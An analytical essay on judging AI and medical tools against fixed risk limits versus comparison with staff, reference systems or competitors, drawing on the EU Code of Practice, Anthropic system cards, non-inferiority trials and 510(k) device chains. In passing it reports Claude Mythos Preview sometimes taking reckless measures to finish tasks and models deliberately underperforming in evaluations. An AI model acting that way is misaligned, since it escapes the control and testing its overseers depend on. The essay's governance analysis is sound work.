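The same exam score can give different percentiles depending on the comparison group, as a dispute over GPT-4 showed. In 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had scored 298 out of 400 on a simulated Uniform Bar Examination, which most American states use to test new lawyers, and that this put it in about the top tenth of test takers. In 2024 Eric Martínez objected that the percentile came from people who sat the exam in February, many of whom were retaking it after failing in July. He found that GPT-4 was below the 69th percentile when compared with a July group. He estimated that it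 was at about the 62nd percentile among first-time test takers and about the 48th among those who passed.

The score of 298 was the same in all these comparisons and above the pass mark in every state that used the exam, so changing the comparison group could not turn the pass into a fail. Martínez also questioned how the essays were graded. A low enough essay mark could, in principle, turn the pass into a fail.

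Passing the bar exam did not show that GPT-4 was fit to practise law, because states set the pass mark for people who have generally been through law school and will answer to a professional body. A verdict based on a fixed standard does not depend on the choice of comparison group, but somebody has to show that the standard suits the use.

### Fixed limits in AI governance

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to define thresholds beyond which a model's severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately reduced. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, a paper from the University of California, Berkeley, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) advise companies and governments on how to set these thresholds. They define intolerable risks by the harm involved, such as severe harm to public safety or human rights, without mentioning what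 competing models do.

Raman and colleagues recommend thresholds with a margin of safety, because nobody can precisely estimate risks or the effect of safeguards. They want many groups, not only developers, to help set the thresholds. They prefer "good, not perfect" thresholds set before harm occurs.

Their scheme still uses comparison. To tell a minimal increase in risk from a substantial one, they would compare the model with an appropriate base case, as in an estimate of marginal risk. This is consistent with a fixed limit, since a limit can apply to added risk. But the comparison doesn't show how much added risk is too much, so somebody has to decide that separately.

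Raman and colleagues also describe a difficulty that the hospital's errors do not raise. Estimates of the risk of rare or novel catastrophes depend on debatable assumptions and may give a very broad range instead of a clear line. Developers therefore often set thresholds for a model's capabilities, which are easier to test than risk but are an imperfect proxy for it.

The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out a procedure for applying a limit. Developers can sign the Code to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter, whose working groups were chaired by Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, concerns general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It doesn't cover the systems built on those models, so it could apply to the model inside Tool A but not to Tool A itself.

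Under Measure 4.1, a developer describes how it will decide whether each systemic risk is acceptable, and justifies the method. For the main risks, it defines measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities, including at least one that the model has not reached. It then applies these tiers with a safety margin, which allows for tests that fail to bring out everything a model can do, improvements after the assessment, and people who get round the safeguards.

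Under Measure 4.2, the developer may continue to develop, sell or use the model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. If they are not, or soon will not be, it must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess the risks again. Neither measure makes an exception for a model that is safer than its rivals. They also don't mention the model's benefits, and Fischhoff and colleagues would consider that a serious omission.

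Comparisons do affect other duties in the Code. A developer need not protect a model from theft if anyone can already download a more capable one, presumably because a thief would gain little. The Code also has a rule for models similar to one whose risks the developer has already found acceptable.

The Code lets the developer choose the level of each limit. A limit that doesn't depend on the candidates can therefore still depend on the company that wants to release them, and a company could set its next tier just above its latest model. As a check, the developer must report to the EU's AI Office why the risks are acceptable and when that justification would no longer hold.

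*Construct Validity of Claude Opus 4.8's System Card* illustrates a risk of letting a company set its own limits. It says that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, raised one threshold for dangerous ability but presented the change as a clarification. A higher threshold is easier for a model to stay below. The paper adds that Opus 4.8's failure to reach the new threshold does not show whether it reached the old one.

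### When the best-aligned model is also the riskiest

Anthropic published a *System Card*, a report on how it tested a model and what it found, for Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. In it, Anthropic called the model the best-aligned it had trained, by essentially all available measures. A model is aligned to the extent that it behaves as its developer intends. Yet Anthropic also rated the overall risk from misaligned models "very low, but higher than for previous models".

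*Excerpts and Notes on Mythos Model Card* reproduces a passage of the card in which Anthropic writes that Mythos Preview is its best-aligned released model "by a significant margin", but that it probably carries more alignment-related risk than any of the company's earlier releases.

The two claims are compatible because risk also depends on how much harm a misaligned action can do. In a separate risk report, Anthropic said that Mythos Preview was far more capable than earlier models, better at working around restrictions, and used with more autonomy. *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* reports that Anthropic's staff often let the model do more with less supervision because it seemed so reliable. On the rare occasions when it failed, it sometimes took reckless measures to finish a difficult task.

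Suppose an older model takes a damaging action in 1 task in 10,000, and each such action causes 1 unit of harm. A newer model does so in only 1 task in 50,000, but each action causes 10 units because the model is more capable and fewer people are watching it. Over 50,000 tasks, the older model causes 5 units of harm and the newer one causes 10. The harm doubles even though the rate of damaging actions falls by four-fifths. If people gave the newer model more freedom because it had a better record than the older one, the comparison contributed to the risk.

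A comparison on alignment would favor Mythos Preview, while a comparison on alignment-related risk would favor one of its predecessors. Neither comparison shows whether the risk is acceptable. Despite a low overall risk rating, Anthropic gave only selected partners access to the model, largely because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic noted that its scaling policy, the company's own set of safety rules, had not required this restriction.

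Critics dispute even the claim that the model was the best aligned. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos*, quotes one who thinks Anthropic could have claimed only new high scores on its alignment tests. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues there that Anthropic trained away the visible signs of strategic thinking towards unwanted actions, and so lost a warning. If he is right, the ranking measured how the models behaved in tests and was a poor guide to their alignment.

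Anthropic's ratings of other models show that the level of risk and the comparison with earlier models can change separately. Before Mythos Preview, Anthropic rated the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 "very low but not negligible". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 rates the model's alignment risk as very low, though higher than for earlier Sonnet models. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 5* quotes a rating for that model of "very low, but higher than for models released before Mythos Preview".

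| Model | Rating of alignment or sabotage risk | Comparison given with the rating |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Very low | Higher than for previous models |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Very low | Higher than for previous Sonnet models |
| Claude Opus 5 | Very low | Higher than for models before Mythos Preview |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 | Low | One step above the earlier rating |

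Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from very low to low with Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. It attributed the change to its greater uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. The rating could have risen for this reason even if the models' ranking relative to each other had stayed the same.

Part of the case for very low risk in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 was that the model was no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which the company had already assessed as posing very low alignment risk. If the new uncertainty extends to Fable 5, it also weakens the case for Opus 5.

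Verbal ratings are also weak limits because a company can repeatedly report that risk has risen and still call it "very low" if nobody has defined where "very low" ends. The hospital's limit of 1 per 1,000 prevents this because it specifies where acceptable risk ends.

### A limit of 1 when the staff make 6

The hospital's limit has a different problem. It rules out Tool A, and unless it also applies to the current arrangement, the work goes back to staff who make more errors. Supporters of the comparative view consider this reason enough not to let a limit decide what is acceptable.

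The objection is weaker when the present arrangement does not cause the same kind of harm. At the hospital, the harm is already happening, but if a developer withholds a model that might help someone make a biological weapon, its customers can usually keep using the models they have.

One reply is to apply the limit to the staff as well. This is consistent, and managers then know that present practice needs repair even if no better tool appears. But the network can't comply with the limit tonight, because every way it has of producing a summary breaks it, so it has to compare 4 and 6 to choose between them. Supporters who give this reply can still use the limit to judge the hospital's options, but they can't use it to choose among them.

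Another reply is that the network should widen its search. A limit gives it a reason to search and a point at which to stop, and Lipton thought scientists could not get these from comparison alone. The network might combine Tool A with the pharmacist's check, which was supposed to cut the staff's errors from 6 to 2. If the pharmacist also caught two-thirds of Tool A's errors, about 1.3 per 1,000 would remain, and a further check would have to catch a quarter of those to reach the limit of 1. The search may fail, and while it continues, patients may be getting the staff's 6 errors. It also takes up the time of pharmacists, who might prevent more harm elsewhere in the hospital, and a limit on errors in summaries does not count that loss.

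The network could also install Tool A for six months with extra checks, record that it does not meet the limit, and remove it at the end unless someone has shown that it does. At 5,000 summaries a month, patients would face 60 fewer serious errors than at the staff's rate, even if the checks caught nothing. A supporter of the comparative view would recommend something similar, but the end date puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to keep the tool.

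The drawback is that a comparison decides what patients get for those six months, and possibly for much longer. By the end, the hospital will have organised its work around the tool, and its doctors may be out of practice at writing summaries. The vendor, already paid for a tool that makes 4 errors, will have less reason to build one that makes 1. If the network extends the arrangement every time it expires, it will be choosing by comparison, regardless of its written limit.

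## The view that comparison with an accepted reference system is enough

Suppose a neighbouring hospital group has used another tool, Tool R, for two years. The group checked R's summaries against patients' records, found 0.7 serious errors per 1,000, and accepted the tool under the same limit the network has proposed, 1 per 1,000. The vendor has stopped selling R to new customers and offers the network a successor, Tool S. People who hold the third view think the network doesn't have to assess S from scratch, because if R is acceptable and S is hardly any worse, S is acceptable too.

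The full inference has four premises:

- R is acceptable.
- S is no worse than R by more than a margin that the network set before the test.
- The test would have shown a larger difference if there had been one.
- The network will use S in conditions like those in which the neighbouring group accepted R.

The reference system has error rate *r* and the chosen system has error rate *s*. With a margin of *M*, the comparison shows that *s* < *r* + *M*. To conclude that *s* is within the limit *L*, the network also needs *r* + *M* ≤ *L*, so the margin can be at most *L* − *r*, which is 1.0 − 0.7 = 0.3.

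Under Nebel's rule, if one tool is acceptable, so is any better one. The reference view extends acceptability to a tool that may be slightly worse than R, which is safe only because R performs better than it must to be acceptable. If R made exactly 1 error per 1,000, the network could not accept anything worse than R based on R's record.

The inference does not specify why the reference system, R, was accepted. If a group accepted R because it met a fixed limit, the group can use that limit to work out how far another system may fall short of R. A group that accepted R only because it was the best option at the time has no such limit, and will struggle to explain why a shortfall of 0.3 is tolerable but one of 0.5 is not.

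### What goes wrong when a premise is missing

Tool A is no worse than the staff, but this doesn't show that it is acceptable unless someone has judged the staff's 6 errors per 1,000 acceptable.

Without a margin, people tend to run a small test, find no statistically significant difference and claim that the systems are equivalent. In 1,000 summaries, R would typically make one serious error or none, and a tool with four times its rate of serious errors would make about three. These counts are too small to distinguish the two reliably. The network also has to set the margin before the test, because otherwise it could choose one that the result already satisfies.

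A test can also hide a difference. Suppose S really makes 1.2 errors per 1,000, which is over the limit and 0.5 more than R makes. If tired reviewers catch only half the errors in each set of summaries, they will count 0.6 for S and 0.35 for R. The measured gap is then only 0.25, so S passes a test with a margin of 0.3. Having the reviewers read more summaries would not correct this.

Finally, the neighbouring group may treat mostly short, simple cases. If the network's patients have longer stays, R might make 1.4 errors per 1,000 for them and S 1.6. S would still be within 0.3 of R, but R itself would now fail.

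### How drug regulators use the inference

Medicine has the most developed version of this reasoning. When a drug already prevents deaths or permanent injury, researchers generally can't justify giving some patients a placebo, so they compare a new drug with the existing one. In a non-inferiority trial, they try to show that the new drug is not worse than the existing one by more than a set margin. Researchers have also used this design to test AI, including in a large Swedish trial of breast cancer screening.

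The logic comes from ICH E10, an international guideline that the FDA, the US drug and medical device regulator, publishes as its own guidance. The FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) adds the statistics. Both start from the problem that two drugs can perform alike because neither works. Since 1985, FDA regulations have required anyone who relies on similar results in a trial as evidence of effectiveness to explain why the drugs should be considered effective in that trial.

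Researchers therefore start with the benefit that the old drug reliably gives over a placebo. The FDA calls this whole benefit M1, and it is the largest margin anyone can defend. A new drug that falls short of the old one by less than M1 does at least some good. That is usually not enough, so researchers choose a smaller margin, M2, which preserves a worthwhile share of the old drug's benefit.

Suppose earlier trials showed that a drug saves at least 4 lives per 100 patients, so M1 is 4. Doctors want any replacement to keep at least half of that benefit, so they set M2 at 2. In the new trial, 1 more patient per 100 dies on the new drug than on the old one, with a 95% confidence interval (a range of plausible values for the true difference) from 0.2 to 1.8. The new drug passes because the whole interval is below 2, but the trial also shows that it is worse than the old drug, because the whole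 interval is above 0. The FDA gives a result of this kind as an illustration, and warns that a "non-inferior" drug has been shown to be effective but may still be less effective than its comparator.

The new trial has no placebo group, so it can't measure how much good the old drug is doing. Researchers have to assume that the old drug works as well now as it did in the earlier trials, which statisticians call the constancy assumption. If ordinary care has improved so much that the old drug now saves only 1 life per 100, a new drug that saves nobody would trail it by just 1 life per 100 and could pass with a margin of 2. To make the assumption credible, E10 recommends that the new trial match the earlier ones in patients, doses, other treatments allowed and outcomes measured.

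A trial also needs assay sensitivity, the ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective one. A trial demonstrates this ability if it finds a difference. If it finds no important difference, researchers must argue for assay sensitivity from the record of similar trials and from how well they ran their own. That record is poor for some conditions, including depression, anxiety and dementia, where drugs often fail to beat a placebo in trials despite good evidence that they work. Under E10, a finding of non-inferiority is uninformative if nobody can show that trials of the same design reliably detect the drug's effect.

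A non-inferiority trial also weakens the incentive to do careful work. A company trying to show that its drug beats a placebo has a strong reason to make sure that patients have the disease and take their pills, because lapses shrink the difference it hopes to find. In a non-inferiority trial, the same lapses make the drugs look alike, which can help the company. E10 adds that imprecise measurement, by contrast, widens the confidence interval and makes the margin harder to meet.

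Where ethics permit, researchers can avoid much of the guesswork by giving one group the new drug, one the old drug and one a placebo. If the old drug beats the placebo, the trial can detect an effect of that size, and researchers can compare the two drugs knowing that the old one worked.

The FDA's 2016 guidance covers effectiveness and makes no recommendations on using non-inferiority trials to assess safety. E10 discusses trials meant to show that a drug lacks a particular side effect. Such a trial should ordinarily include another drug known to cause the side effect, so that researchers can tell whether the trial would have detected it. The hospital could do something similar by planting errors in some of the summaries and counting how many the reviewers find.

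The drug trial's margin comes from the gap between the old drug and no treatment, while the hospital's comes from the gap between R and the limit. In both cases the margin depends on a level that comparing the two products can't establish.

### What the hospital's margin would require

A margin of 0.3 assumes that R makes exactly 0.7 errors per 1,000 summaries. If the neighbouring group counted 70 errors in 100,000 summaries, the 95% confidence interval for R's true rate extends up to about 0.88, and a careful network would cut the margin to 0.12. If it counted 14 errors in 20,000 summaries, the measured rate is still 0.7, but the interval extends up to about 1.17. The group then can't be confident that R meets the limit, so S gets no margin.

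Showing that S is within the margin requires checking many summaries. If S is exactly as good as R, the network would have to check about 163,000 summaries from each tool to have a 90% chance of ruling out a shortfall of 0.3 at the usual standard of confidence. With a margin of 0.12, it would need about a million from each.

The network could instead test S directly. It could show with the same confidence that S makes fewer than 1 error per 1,000 by checking about 82,000 summaries from S alone, a quarter of the total for the comparison with a margin of 0.3. When a limit exists and reviewers can count the errors, testing a tool against the limit takes less checking than comparing it with a reference.

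But running R beside S also tests the reviewers. In the earlier example, where they caught half the errors and S's true rate was 1.2, a direct test would have measured S's rate as 0.6 and passed it with no sign of a problem. The comparison also passed S, but it measured R's rate as 0.35 instead of its recorded 0.7. That should make the network suspicious, just as E10 treats an unusually high or low result for the old drug as a sign that something important has changed. The network might therefore do best to test S directly and include a smaller number of R's summaries to check the count.

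Comparison is more useful when nobody can count the harm. A hospital can find a missing allergy by checking a record, but a developer can't wait to see how many biological attacks its model contributes to.

### "Similarly safe or safer" models in the EU Code

The EU's Code of Practice contains a version of the inference for these harder cases. The Code dates from 10 July 2025, and *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among its signatories. Appendix 2 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* describes when a developer may treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than a "safe reference model". The developer decides this separately for each systemic risk, so a model can have the status for cyber-attacks but not for manipulation.

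A model can serve as a safe reference only if it has gone through the full risk assessment, its risks were found acceptable, and the EU's AI Office has received the report. There must also be no other reasonable grounds for thinking that its risks are unacceptable. The developer making the comparison must know enough about the reference model's design, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards. The Code presumes this for the developer's own models. For anyone else's, the developer needs all the information that a full assessment would require, including the trained weights, so a company normally can't use a rival's closed model as its reference.

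The new model then has to meet three conditions:

- The developer foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference on light benchmarks of general ability and of abilities relevant to the risk. The developer may disregard minor increases that don't materially raise the risk.
- The developer knows of no difference in capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that could foreseeably raise the risk materially, and has no other reason to think that the risk is materially higher.

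These conditions closely match the inference about Tool S, except that a lower score is better here because the danger comes from what the new model can do. The Code also requires a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for measurement error and for gaps in what the developer knows about the reference. This margin has the opposite effect to a non-inferiority margin. Tool S may be up to 0.3 worse than R and still pass, whereas a developer that applies a safety margin must reject some models that seem to pass, in case the measurements are wrong.

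The comparison also needs assay sensitivity, the ability to detect a difference between the models if there is one. If two models both score 98% on an easy benchmark, the benchmark can't show which is more capable. A model can also score low because the testers didn't bring out its full ability, or because it deliberately underperformed. The Code requires developers to guard against both problems in their evaluations, but it calls for benchmark scores only on capabilities. For the model's tendencies and safeguards, the developer has to consider "known differences", and a developer that has investigated less will know of fewer differences.

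A model with this status gets less scrutiny. Its developer need not have outside evaluators test it for that risk before release, or give them free access to it afterwards, and need not publish a summary of the model's report. If the model has the status for every risk the developer has identified, the developer also need not update that report every six months. The developer must still decide under Measure 4.1 whether the model's risks are acceptable. The Code thus uses the comparison to decide how much scrutiny a model needs, which is more modest than the third view.

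If the reference model later loses its accepted status, the developer has six months to find another reference or put the new model through all the checks it skipped. The new model's acceptance therefore continues to depend on the reference's, but the new model can stay on the market in the meantime with less scrutiny than it should have had.

The weak point is an exception that lets a model already on the market before the Code came out serve as a reference without a full assessment. The experts who chaired the drafting named OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the most advanced models on the EU market at the time. Each could qualify if its developer has no reasonable grounds for thinking its risks unacceptable. But a developer may lack such grounds only because nobody looked, so their absence is weaker evidence than an assessment that found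 the risks acceptable.

The exception has a practical justification, since without it there would have been no reference models when the Code appeared. It is also limited, because the new model can't be materially more capable than the old one. A developer could use a 2025 model to exempt a smaller or cheaper version from some of the checks, but not a flagship model meant to outperform it.

### How the standard slips when comparisons form a chain

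The main criticism of the reference view is that each newly accepted system can become the reference for the next. Suppose Tool S makes 0.9 errors per 1,000. That is 0.2 more than R, within the allowed margin of 0.3, so S passes. Two years later the vendor replaces it with Tool T, which makes 1.1. The network compares T with S, finds another shortfall of 0.2 and accepts T, even though T is 0.4 worse than R and exceeds the limit.

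| Tool | Errors per 1,000 | Shortfall against its predecessor | Within 0.3 of its predecessor? | Shortfall against R | Within the limit of 1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 0.7 | – | – | – | Yes |
| S | 0.9 | 0.2 | Yes | 0.2 | Yes |
| T | 1.1 | 0.2 | Yes | 0.4 | No |

In general, after *k* replacements the error rate can reach almost *r* + *kM*, which exceeds any limit if the chain is long enough. This is a form of the sorites paradox, in which removing one grain never seems to stop a heap being a heap, yet removing enough grains does.

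The network mistakenly kept the same margin when it changed the reference. The margin of 0.3 was the difference between R and the limit. Tool S is 0.2 closer to the limit than R, so a tool compared with S should get a margin of only 0.1, and T would fail. Anyone who has forgotten how the margin was set will see no reason to reduce it.

The Code doesn't rule out chains of this kind, because under Appendix 2 a model that was "similarly safe" to one reference can become a reference itself once its developer has found its risks acceptable and sent the AI Office its report. At each step, the developer may disregard a minor increase in capability. The risk tiers under Measure 4.1 are meant to stop the chain from going too far, but they can do so only if the developer doesn't change them.

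### How often chains cause trouble in drug trials

Medical statisticians call this kind of slippage biocreep. In *Bio-creep in Non-inferiority Clinical Trials* (2010), Siobhan Everson-Stewart and Scott Emerson simulated long series of drug trials to see when an ineffective or harmful drug would eventually be approved. They varied the quality of the new drugs, the choice of comparator and the statistical methods. Biocreep was rare except when the comparator's effect changed from one trial to the next, violating the constancy assumption.

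In the hospital example, a tool passes only if the whole confidence interval for its shortfall is below the margin of 0.3. If the network checks 163,000 summaries from each tool, S has about one chance in six of passing, because its true shortfall is 0.2 and the interval will usually extend past the margin. T, compared with S, has about one chance in seven. The chance that both pass is about 1 in 40.

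This protection depends on strict statistics. If the network compares only the measured rates, S and T would each pass most of the time. The protection also weakens as tests get larger, because a very large test can establish that a shortfall of 0.2 is below 0.3. And vendors can update software far more often than drug companies replace drugs, so a chain of AI systems can grow long in a few years.

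Everson-Stewart and Emerson's exception is also worrying for AI, because conditions of use can change between comparisons. For example, doctors who trusted S may check T's drafts less carefully, and the hospital may start using the tool for more complicated patients.

### Half a century of comparing medical devices

The United States has relied on chains of comparisons for medical devices since 1976. Under section 510(k) of its food and drug law, a manufacturer can bring a device to market by showing that it is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already legally on sale. The two must have the same intended use. If their technology differs, the manufacturer must show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate and doesn't raise different questions of safety and effectiveness.

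The predicate may itself have reached the market through comparison with an earlier device, and so may that device. Many of these chains go back to devices sold before the law took effect on 28 May 1976, and nobody had to prove that those devices were safe or effective. The Code makes the same kind of exception for models marketed before July 2025.

At the FDA's request, the Institute of Medicine, an American advisory body, reviewed the 510(k) system in *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011). It found that clearance is not a determination that a device is safe or effective, because the law requires only that the device be equivalent to another one. The institute concluded that reform could not make the process a reliable test of safety, and it recommended that the FDA work on a replacement. It added that it was not claiming the devices on the market were unsafe.

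One notorious chain of clearances led to the ASR metal hip implants made by DePuy, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson. DePuy recalled them in 2010 after too many patients had needed a second operation. In 2013 Brent Ardaugh, Stephen Graves and Rita Redberg traced one of the implants back through 95 earlier devices over more than five decades. Each clearance relied on similarity to earlier products, and none required a clinical trial of the new combination of parts.

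Diana Zuckerman, Paul Brown and Steven Nissen reported in 2011 that 80 of the 113 most serious recalls between 2005 and 2009, or 71%, involved devices cleared under 510(k). Most of the devices the FDA reviews take this route, however, so most recalls would involve them even if the route were no riskier than the alternative. In a more informative comparison, Kushal Kadakia and colleagues found in 2023 that devices whose predicates had been subject to the most serious kind of recall were about six times as likely to have such a recall themselves as similar devices with other predicates. Inherited design faults would produce this pattern. Some of it may arise because certain kinds of device are more dangerous, although the researchers chose their comparison group to limit that problem.

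AI devices take the same route. Urs Muehlematter, Christian Bluethgen and Kerstin Vokinger showed in 2023 that more than a third of the AI devices they traced descended from a predicate that did not use AI. Such devices are claimed to be equivalent to a product that works very differently, and the older technology's record may not predict how the new one fails. In 2025 Branden Lee and colleagues examined 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. Sixty of them had 182 recalls between them, about 43% of which came within a year of authorisation. Mistakes in diagnosis or measurement were the most common cause, and most of the recalled devices had reached the market without clinical validation. These figures suggest that the initial comparison missed faults that ordinary use soon exposed, though some of the recalls may have needed only a software fix.

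Supporters of 510(k) point out that most new devices are small modifications of familiar ones. A full clinical trial for every new catheter would be expensive and would delay improvements while patients kept using the older version. The FDA can also ask for test data and set special requirements for particular types of device. The law professor Ralph Hall calculated that more than 99.5% of the 510(k) submissions he studied did not lead to a recall of the most serious kind. Some recalls also result from manufacturing mistakes, which a trial before launch would not have caught.

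This is a strong defence of the route for simple devices, where engineers understand what a change of material or shape will do. It answers the objection about chains less well, because recalls depend on someone noticing a fault, and people rarely notice that a product is slightly worse than its predecessor. If a hospital's rate of serious errors rose from 0.7 to 1.1 per 1,000 summaries over two replacements, 5,000 summaries a month would contain two more serious errors than before. Perhaps nobody would notice the increase, and nobody would recall the tool because of it.

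### Comparing a new model with the world before AI

Developers face a similar choice of reference when they estimate marginal risk. In *Marginal Risk Relative to What?*, Jide Alaga and Michael Chen (2025) distinguish the risk in a world without AI (a pre-AI baseline) from the risk in a world that includes the models already available (a post-AI baseline).

Suppose experts put the yearly risk of some kind of attack at 100 units in a world without AI, and each new model adds 3 units. After ten models, the risk is 130 units. Each developer could truthfully say that its own model raised the existing risk by no more than 3%, while the public faces 30% more risk than it would without AI.

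The post-AI baseline suits a developer that wants to know what difference its own decision will make. Withholding the tenth model prevents 3 units of risk, not 30. A regulator who wants to know how much danger AI has added in total needs the pre-AI baseline, and would miss most of the increase by looking at one release at a time. The choice also affects incentives, because a post-AI baseline lets a company use a competitor's risky release to justify its own. Some companies have reserved the right to relax their safeguards if a rival does.

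The pre-AI baseline gets harder to estimate every year. Once programmers, criminals and security staff all use AI, nobody can observe what they would have managed without it. Researchers can still give some volunteers a model and others only a search engine. But people used to working with AI may do worse without it than they would have before it existed, which would make the model's contribution look too large. The search engine may also include AI, which would make the model's contribution look too small.

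### Ways to keep the standard from slipping

One remedy is to keep comparing every new tool with the original reference, R. The network would then find that T is 0.4 worse and reject it. But vendors withdraw old products, and R may eventually stop working with the hospital's record system. The network could instead keep a large set of patient records, with R's summaries and the errors reviewers found in them, and run each new tool on the same records. The records would slowly become less representative of the hospital's current patients, and a vendor that obtained them could tune its tool to do well on them.

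A permanent reference can also keep standards low. In 2018 the FDA said that nearly a fifth of 510(k) clearances relied on predicates more than ten years old, and it wanted manufacturers to compare their devices with newer ones. Doing so raises the standard when products are improving but lowers it when they are getting worse. Requiring manufacturers to match both R and the best tool now in use would avoid both problems, but they would have to pay for two comparisons.

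Another remedy is to keep the limit and recalculate the margin whenever the reference changes. In 2019 the FDA went further and created a version of 510(k) for certain well-understood devices, including some catheters and orthopaedic screws. A manufacturer can show that its device meets the FDA's published performance criteria instead of testing it side by side with a predicate. This works when experts know which measurements matter, but it would be difficult to write such criteria for a general-purpose AI model.

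The network could also test a tool against the limit at regular intervals and rely on comparisons in between. If it allows three replacements between direct tests, it can split the 0.3 into a margin of 0.1 for each. Even if every replacement is worse by the full margin, the third will make no more than 1 error per 1,000. But a smaller difference is harder to rule out, so each comparison needs far more summaries, and three such comparisons would take much more work than testing each new tool directly. For a hospital that can count its errors, the comparison is therefore most useful as a quick check to stop a clearly worse update, and acceptance still depends on a count against the limit.

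## Whether rejecting every candidate is a real option

So far the hospital network has been free to reject all three tools and leave the summaries to its staff. With that option included, Tool A ranks first and the staff second, ahead of Tools B and C. If only errors matter, A is worth installing, and B and C are not. A ranking without the staff would still show that A is the best tool, but not whether the network should install any of them.

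A supporter of a fixed limit can reject A whether or not the staff are on the list, because its 4 errors exceed the limit of 1. But a supporter of the comparative view has to ask why the staff are missing. If somebody forgot them, the ranking is incomplete and the network should put them back. If the network can't go on using its staff, the three tools are the only options, and on the comparative view the best of them is acceptable however bad it is. Tool C would then be acceptable if the vendors of A and B withdrew their products.

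If a network can't refuse every tool, people on both sides would tell it to install the best one on offer. Supporters of a limit would add that the tool is still unacceptable and that somebody should explain why the network had no better choice.

### How a buyer loses the option

Usually somebody removes the option of rejecting every candidate, often without meaning to. Suppose the network announces in January that a tool will take over the summaries on 1 July, and fills the doctors' freed hours with extra clinics from that date. Testing finishes in June. The doctors could still write the summaries, but only late and in a hurry, and they might make 20 serious errors per 1,000 instead of 6. All three tools would then beat the no-deployment option, including C, whose rate of 15 per 1,000 is two and a half times the doctors' rate in January.

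The comparison in June is correct. The network went wrong in January, when it gave up its existing arrangement before it knew whether any tool could replace it. Supporters of the comparative view can fairly say that this was also a choice, and that the network should have compared its consequences with those of waiting. But a reviewer can't see the mistake from the June figures alone, so they should also ask what rejecting every candidate would have meant when the project began.

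In a tender, where a buyer invites bids and scores them, the rules can prevent the buyer from rejecting every bid. Suppose the network gives up to 60 points for accuracy and 40 for price. The tool with the fewest errors gets all 60 points, a tool with twice as many errors gets 30, and price is scored the same way. If the network has to award the contract to the highest total, some vendor will win. The points and the winner would be the same if every tool made ten times as many errors.

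The network could set a minimum that a bid must meet before anyone scores it, or score the present arrangement as another bid. It also needs the right to award no contract. British public buyers have that right under the Procurement Act 2023, provided they publish a notice of the decision. A manager who has promised savings by July may still feel unable to use that right.

### When competitors become the baseline

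Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, have a harder version of this problem, because a developer that rejects its own model can't stop others from releasing theirs. If its rivals will release something similar anyway, a world without such models no longer seems to be an option. The developer may then measure its model's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to a world that already contains its rivals' models.

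Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), examined how common this is. Of the thirteen organisations that had published a safety framework by October 2025, they found at least six that referred to competitors' models, openly or by implication:

- Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of its capability thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection.
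- OpenAI might do so if another developer released a highly capable model without comparable safeguards.
- Google DeepMind might relax its security for a model whose capabilities did not differ meaningfully from those of public models with weaker security.
- Meta treated a model as critically risky only if a given catastrophe would not happen without that particular model.
- Microsoft considered what a model added to existing tools, including models that anyone can download.
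- Amazon considered what a model added to public research and existing tools, which might include other models.

If two companies had equally dangerous models, Meta's test, taken literally, would count neither as critical, because without one model the catastrophe could still happen through the other. Williams and colleagues could not tell how Meta applies the test in practice.

Only Anthropic and OpenAI gave reasons for looking at competitors. Anthropic said it would add little to the risk. OpenAI said another developer's unprotected model would limit how much OpenAI's safeguards could achieve. Both reasons are partly sound, since a burdensome precaution that makes nobody safer is a waste. Williams and colleagues suspect that companies also worry about falling behind less careful rivals, although no framework gives this as a reason. They find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading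 a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor has caused more deaths.

The argument fails in aviation because each airline's passengers depend on that airline's planes. It fails for hospitals for the same reason. If a neighbouring hospital installs Tool C, that hospital's patients suffer from C's errors, and the network's patients are as safe as before. The argument can only work for harms that one bad model is enough to cause.

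### What a developer would have to show

A developer that wants to lower its safeguards on these grounds must establish three things, and Williams and colleagues think each is very difficult.

First, the rival's model must really have crossed the capability threshold. Developers struggle to establish this even for their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections in May 2025, it had not yet determined whether the model needed them. For a rival's model, a developer may have to rely on published claims, which may be exaggerated.

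Next, the rival must lack equivalent safeguards. Companies keep some safeguards secret, and an outsider can't detect all of them by watching how a model behaves. Two companies may also use different techniques that work equally well.

Finally, lowering the developer's own safeguards must not meaningfully raise the total risk. The developer has to decide how large a rise counts as meaningful, which safeguards it can relax, and by how much. If it has overestimated the rival's abilities or underestimated the rival's safeguards, it will relax its own more than it should. Since relaxing safeguards saves money, a developer has little incentive to look hard for either mistake.

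Whether total risk stays the same depends on the kind of harm. For deliberate misuse, such as making a biological weapon, it stays the same only if criminals know about the less protected model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using both models together. Williams and colleagues consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely to hold. A terrorist might never have heard of the riskier model and try a famous one instead, or might combine two models with different strengths to do what neither could do alone.

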